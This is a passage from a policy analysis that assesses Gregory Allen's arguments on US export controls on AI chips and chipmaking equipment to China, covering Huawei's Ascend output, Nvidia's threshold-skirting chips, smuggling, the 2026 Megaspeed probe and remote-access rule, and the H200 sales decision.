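The gap in AI chips, however, grew. Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip in mid-2019, before Nvidia had one on sale. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

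This counts against Allen's thirteenth judgment, that AI chips gave China a special opportunity. He had reasoned that a chip designed only for AI could outperform a more general processor even if it was made on an older process node. Google's first AI chip used a 28 nm process that was already widely available in China, and Google claimed it ran AI 15 to 30 times faster than the general-purpose chips of the time. But designers with access to better factories could specialize too, and Nvidia did. Its B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion simple calculations a second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the Ascend 950.

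Price makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At that price, the B300 still provides more than three times as much calculation per dollar. The two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar, which matters more than calculation speed for some work, such as generating a model's answers. Allen was also thinking of cheaper products that could do without the newest chips, and figures for data centre chips cannot show whether he was right about those.

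### How many chips Huawei can make

By 2025 Allen was worried about the number of Huawei's chips as well as their quality. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies from TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and each Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI chip, needs two. About a quarter of the chips fail during assembly, so the dies would be enough for about 750,000 working chips.

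SMIC could make more dies for Ascend chips. It got about 80 from each wafer, the silicon disc that chipmakers cut into dies, but only about 16 worked fully. The *Financial Times* had reported a success rate twice as high. Allen's sources disputed this, and he suggested the newspaper's sources might be counting dies that worked at reduced performance. SMIC expected to process 50,000 of these wafers a month by the end of 2025. If all of them went to AI chips, which Allen thought unlikely, they would yield 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 two-die chips before assembly losses. He concluded that China would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two.

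Allen was right about the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. But Nvidia makes about four times as many, and each is far more powerful, so Huawei's 2026 output amounts to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. The main limit on Huawei's production is now high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Allen reported that Huawei had stored at least a year's supply, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

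Huawei's chips also need good software. Nvidia's customers rely on its CUDA platform, which gives programmers free solutions to many hard problems. According to Allen's industry sources, DeepSeek thought in early 2025 that Huawei's alternative would take years to become viable. Allen warned that Huawei would become a much greater threat to Nvidia if DeepSeek devoted itself to improving that software.

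DeepSeek has since done some of this work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said these chips were already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, the system generated about 138 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each request. The task was easier because DeepSeek could reuse stored work for most of the input.

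Training a model is harder than running one. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had reported earlier that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable values, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips can already train very large models, though not necessarily the best ones.

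### Total computing power

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips were probably inside. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger.

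Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will add up to about 880,000. Anyone who counts only the chips inside China will therefore underestimate what its developers can do. But the 2027 forecast dates from October 2026, before Washington moved in November to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, as Parekh described.

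## How the 2022 chip controls work and whether they succeeded

In 2019 Allen advised Washington to put its own competitiveness first. He still held that view in 2022, when he called the Biden administration's new export controls "an astutely targeted step forward" in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. He thought the controls complemented the $52.7 billion that Congress had just committed to the American chip industry. But he now believed the United States could also hold China back, because it dominated several stages of chip production and was using its position in all of them at once.

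Part of the policy became public in early September 2022, when news broke that the Commerce Department had told Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would help Chinese chip designers, who could not win customers because their chips were worse than Nvidia's, and could not improve their chips without customers. The ban, they argued, would give these companies Nvidia's Chinese customers. Allen thought this was a sound objection to a policy that only banned chip sales, but this policy had other parts, which followed on 7 October.

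### The four chokeholds

Allen divided the policy into four "chokeholds", each blocking a way around the previous one. The first is on AI chips. Anyone selling the most powerful ones to China needs a licence, and officials told sellers to expect a refusal, so the requirement works as a ban.

The ban covers every buyer in China, even an American company with a data centre there. Allen attributed this breadth to military-civil fusion, which made it hard to supply Chinese companies without also supplying the armed forces. Washington had tried a narrower ban in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres such as the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the processors instead, and the university built new supercomputers with them. Allen concluded that the only realistic way to keep the chips from the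 military was to stop selling them to China at all. But shell companies can also operate outside China, so buyers could evade the new ban in the same way.

A Chinese company that cannot buy AI chips might design its own. The second chokehold therefore covers design software, which engineers need to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. The three companies that led this market each had most of their staff in the United States. Since a designer could use pirated software, the policy also relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment. A factory in Taiwan that makes a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer risks losing access to that equipment, so the designer may find no foreign factory willing to make its chip.

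It could then turn to a factory in China, so the third chokehold is on manufacturing equipment. For processors, the limit falls at about 16 nm. Factories already making chips more advanced than the limits allowed, such as those of SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, also lost access to some older equipment. They stood to lose the American engineers and spare parts that kept their machines running. Allen noticed that Washington, which had traditionally tried to keep China two generations behind, was now trying to push Chinese factories below the level they had reached.

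The fourth chokehold, on American components, is meant to hinder China if it tries to build the equipment itself. Allen thought this was the most durable American advantage because Chinese companies would have to repeat seven decades of work.

Allen described the whole policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". He wrote that Washington was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business. SMIC has since made 7 nm chips in large numbers, but has struggled to get much further. Allen also noted that China was hoarding equipment before the rules arrived, and that nobody knew at the time how much this would matter.

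### How Nvidia stayed below the limit

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached two thresholds, which Allen gave as 300 trillion calculations per second (300 tera operations) and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect carries data between chips. Officials included the interconnect threshold so that the rule would cover chips for data centres but not those in video game consoles.

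The rule multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it is processing, and sets the threshold at 4,800. Allen's figure of 300 does not appear in the rule. It is 4,800 divided by 16, so it is correct only for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly used to train AI models. For 8-bit numbers, the threshold is 600 trillion operations per second.

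Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same processing speed but a slower interconnect. It also made a version of the newer H100 for China with a slower interconnect.

| Chip | Processing score (threshold 4,800) | Interconnect in gigabytes per second (threshold 600) | Covered by the 2022 rule |
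|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it freely because its interconnect speed was below a second threshold. A slower interconnect makes it harder to train one model on many chips, but the Commerce Department later found that such chips still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, which Allen co-wrote. In October 2023 the department dropped the interconnect threshold, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under the controls. The chips already in China stayed there, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

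The Biden administration took even longer to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. It did so in December 2024, in a package that Allen described in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. By then Huawei had had more than two years to build up its stockpile.

### The gaps Allen saw in 2022

Allen warned in 2022 that the controls did not apply to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese cloud company could buy 10 percent more chips than it needed for each of its foreign data centres and smuggle the surplus home. The October 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to such companies, but they could still rent computing power from data centres they did not own.

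Smuggling also continued. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, federal prosecutors in Texas announced the interception of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, but seizures don't show how many chips got through.

Allen also complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to add companies to the Entity List. It did not add Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer whose customers supplied supercomputers to the military, until two months after the controls came out. Shell companies are a harder problem. In his 2023 testimony, Allen said former officials had told his team that the Chinese or Russian military could set one up in days, while the American government might need years to expose it. Huawei later used shell companies to get its dies from TSMC. The second chokehold only works if a foreign factory knows who its customer is, and TSMC apparently did not.

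The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, was poorly equipped to find out. Its staff told Allen that their databases crashed routinely and that they did most of their work with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. He and his CSIS colleagues recommended another $44.6 million a year for the bureau, a tiny sum compared with the value of the trade it polices. The increase would include $25 million for better technology and $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions.

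The controls' other weak point was that the United States had imposed them without its allies in 2022. Allen wrote in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) that Japan and the Netherlands later tightened their own controls on manufacturing equipment, but did not fully match the American ones.

American companies had found a way around earlier controls too. In 2020 the head of KLA, an American equipment maker, told investors that a new rule would affect tools made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Allen compared the three largest American equipment makers' sales to China with equipment exports from the United States to China. The sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. He concluded that the companies had probably moved production abroad because of the controls. In his view, half measures do nearly all the harm of strict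 controls, including lost American jobs, and bring few of the benefits.

### Megaspeed and the rule on rented chips

In November 2026, a scandal arose over who uses American chips abroad. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, broke export control laws. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns. American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says it takes its duty to obey the controls "extremely seriously".

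Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after revelations of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive alleged to be a Chinese agent, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, recounts that his resignation lasted 11 days and that he then faced questions from Congress about the affair and export controls. The allegation that the former executive was an agent is unproven. Investigators are trying to establish where Megaspeed's chips went and who used them, which matters more for the controls.

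The government was also divided. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported disagreement within the administration over the alleged transfers to China. On 15 November, BIS announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its press release (BIS, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule.

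The rule took effect four days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials fear that chips will be diverted from those countries, but qualifying American companies are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for a factory to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI chip, a change that might have stopped Huawei's orders at TSMC if it had come earlier.

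This closes much of the gap that Allen described in 2022, but it will be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a building in Malaysia, but they cannot see who is using them over the internet. They will have to rely on data centre operators to know who their customers are, and those customers can use shell companies to rent chips as easily as to buy them.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese rivals?

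Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. He has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, but people without that interest have made similar arguments. Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, also thinks the controls help fund Nvidia's future rivals. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that chip restrictions cost American companies sales without crippling Chinese production.

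CSIS, Allen's own think tank, has published some of the arguments against controls. *Collateral Damage*, a CSIS paper, points out that chipmakers have enormous fixed costs and need high sales to cover them. It cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research that found American companies affected by the controls were not replacing lost Chinese customers with new ones in allied countries.

Allen and these critics agree on more than it seems. He accepted in 2022 that a ban on chips alone would help Chinese chip designers, and ITIF considers manufacturing equipment, unlike chips, a true chokepoint. In December 2025 Allen told the Senate that the equipment controls were the most important ones. The dispute is largely about whether those controls are tight enough to stop Chinese companies from meeting the demand that Nvidia can no longer serve.

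Allen argues that China was trying to replace American suppliers anyway. This is his best answer to critics who also assume that China would have relied on those suppliers for longer if Washington had let it. A 2015 government roadmap, written before the United States cut off ZTE, called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production by 2020 and to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before 2030.

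Solar cells and electric cars support his point. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, which now also supply its Chinese competitors. By late 2024, more than 95 percent of the factory's parts came from China. These cases refute the idea that selling to China reliably keeps it dependent, but Allen acknowledged that they do not show that controls would have slowed China down. Chipmaking equipment is much harder to copy than a solar panel, so China might have stayed dependent on it for longer even without controls.

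In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American technology from its production. Allen uses this to show that Chinese companies were not simply reacting to restrictions. But he also says that YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, a reasonable fear after what happened to ZTE. Critics could use the same example against him, as evidence that controls on one company drive others away from American technology.

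Allen replies that the controls made Chinese companies want to replace American technology more, but that they also need parts, expertise and time to do it. The 2022 controls made parts and expertise harder to get. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, or 15 percent by another estimate. Research spending at eight large Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly before the 2022 controls and somewhat more slowly afterwards.

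The slowdown among Chinese equipment makers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls set off a boom. Allen offers two explanations for it and admits that he cannot tell from the data which is right. The controls may have cut Chinese companies off from foreign help, or Chinese factories may have bought so much foreign equipment in advance that they temporarily needed less from domestic suppliers. His figures also leave out Huawei's equipment business, which publishes no such data. This omission is serious because Huawei has had more reason than almost any other company to replace American technology.

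American equipment makers do not seem to have lost much money so far. Every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest increased their sales faster in China than elsewhere. Some of this growth came from stockpiling, so sales may fall later. Allen also cites ASML's finance chief, who said the company forecasts demand from the number of chips the world needs, regardless of which country makes them. The same argument applies to Nvidia as long as other customers will buy every chip it can make. If the AI boom slows, losing sales in China will hurt Nvidia more.

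Allen then asks what would happen if the United States sold nuclear submarines to China. China would take them apart, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, whereas the critics' logic implies that the revenue would pay for better American submarines and China would lose interest in building its own. The example works fairly well for manufacturing equipment, which Chinese companies do buy and copy, but less well for AI chips. Taking a chip apart does not show how to build the factory that made it, and customers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform find it harder to leave, a kind of lock-in that submarine buyers don't face.

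Allen's claims about what the controls achieved have the same problem as his critics'. He told the Senate that without the chip controls, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He is right that Chinese companies complain about the chip shortage. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. Such complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI developers in the short term, but we can infer little from them about whether Huawei will be stronger in 2035 because those developers had to buy from it.

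### Selling the H200

In the same testimony, on 2 December 2025, Allen said computing power was almost certainly America's largest single advantage over China in AI. Six days later, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Industry leaders had argued that American companies needed a bigger share of the Chinese market, while some experts feared the sales would help Chinese AI companies catch up, according to NCUSCR, a nonprofit that works on US-China relations.

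The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its processing score is more than three times the 2022 threshold. Allen had expected Washington to keep that threshold fixed, so that China would fall further behind as chips elsewhere improved. The H200 decision abandoned this approach. He had earlier objected that selling the much weaker H20 would help Chinese AI companies, and that objection applies even more strongly to the H200.

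Beijing then decided to block imports of the H200. Allen discussed the decision and the new American licensing policy on his podcast, in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*. The decision fits his claim that no change in American policy will persuade China to give up on replacing American technology. It also weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent, since China cannot become dependent on chips it refuses to import. But China's government may have thought the shortage of computing power less urgent than Allen did, or cared more about protecting Huawei's sales.

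A year later, Allen was still making the military case for controls. Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, interviewed him for NPR about how advanced American chips could threaten US military superiority if they reached China. His 2023 testimony suggests one limit to this danger, since buying chips would not give China the data it needs to train AI for weapons. He said that this data must closely resemble combat and is hard to collect in peacetime.
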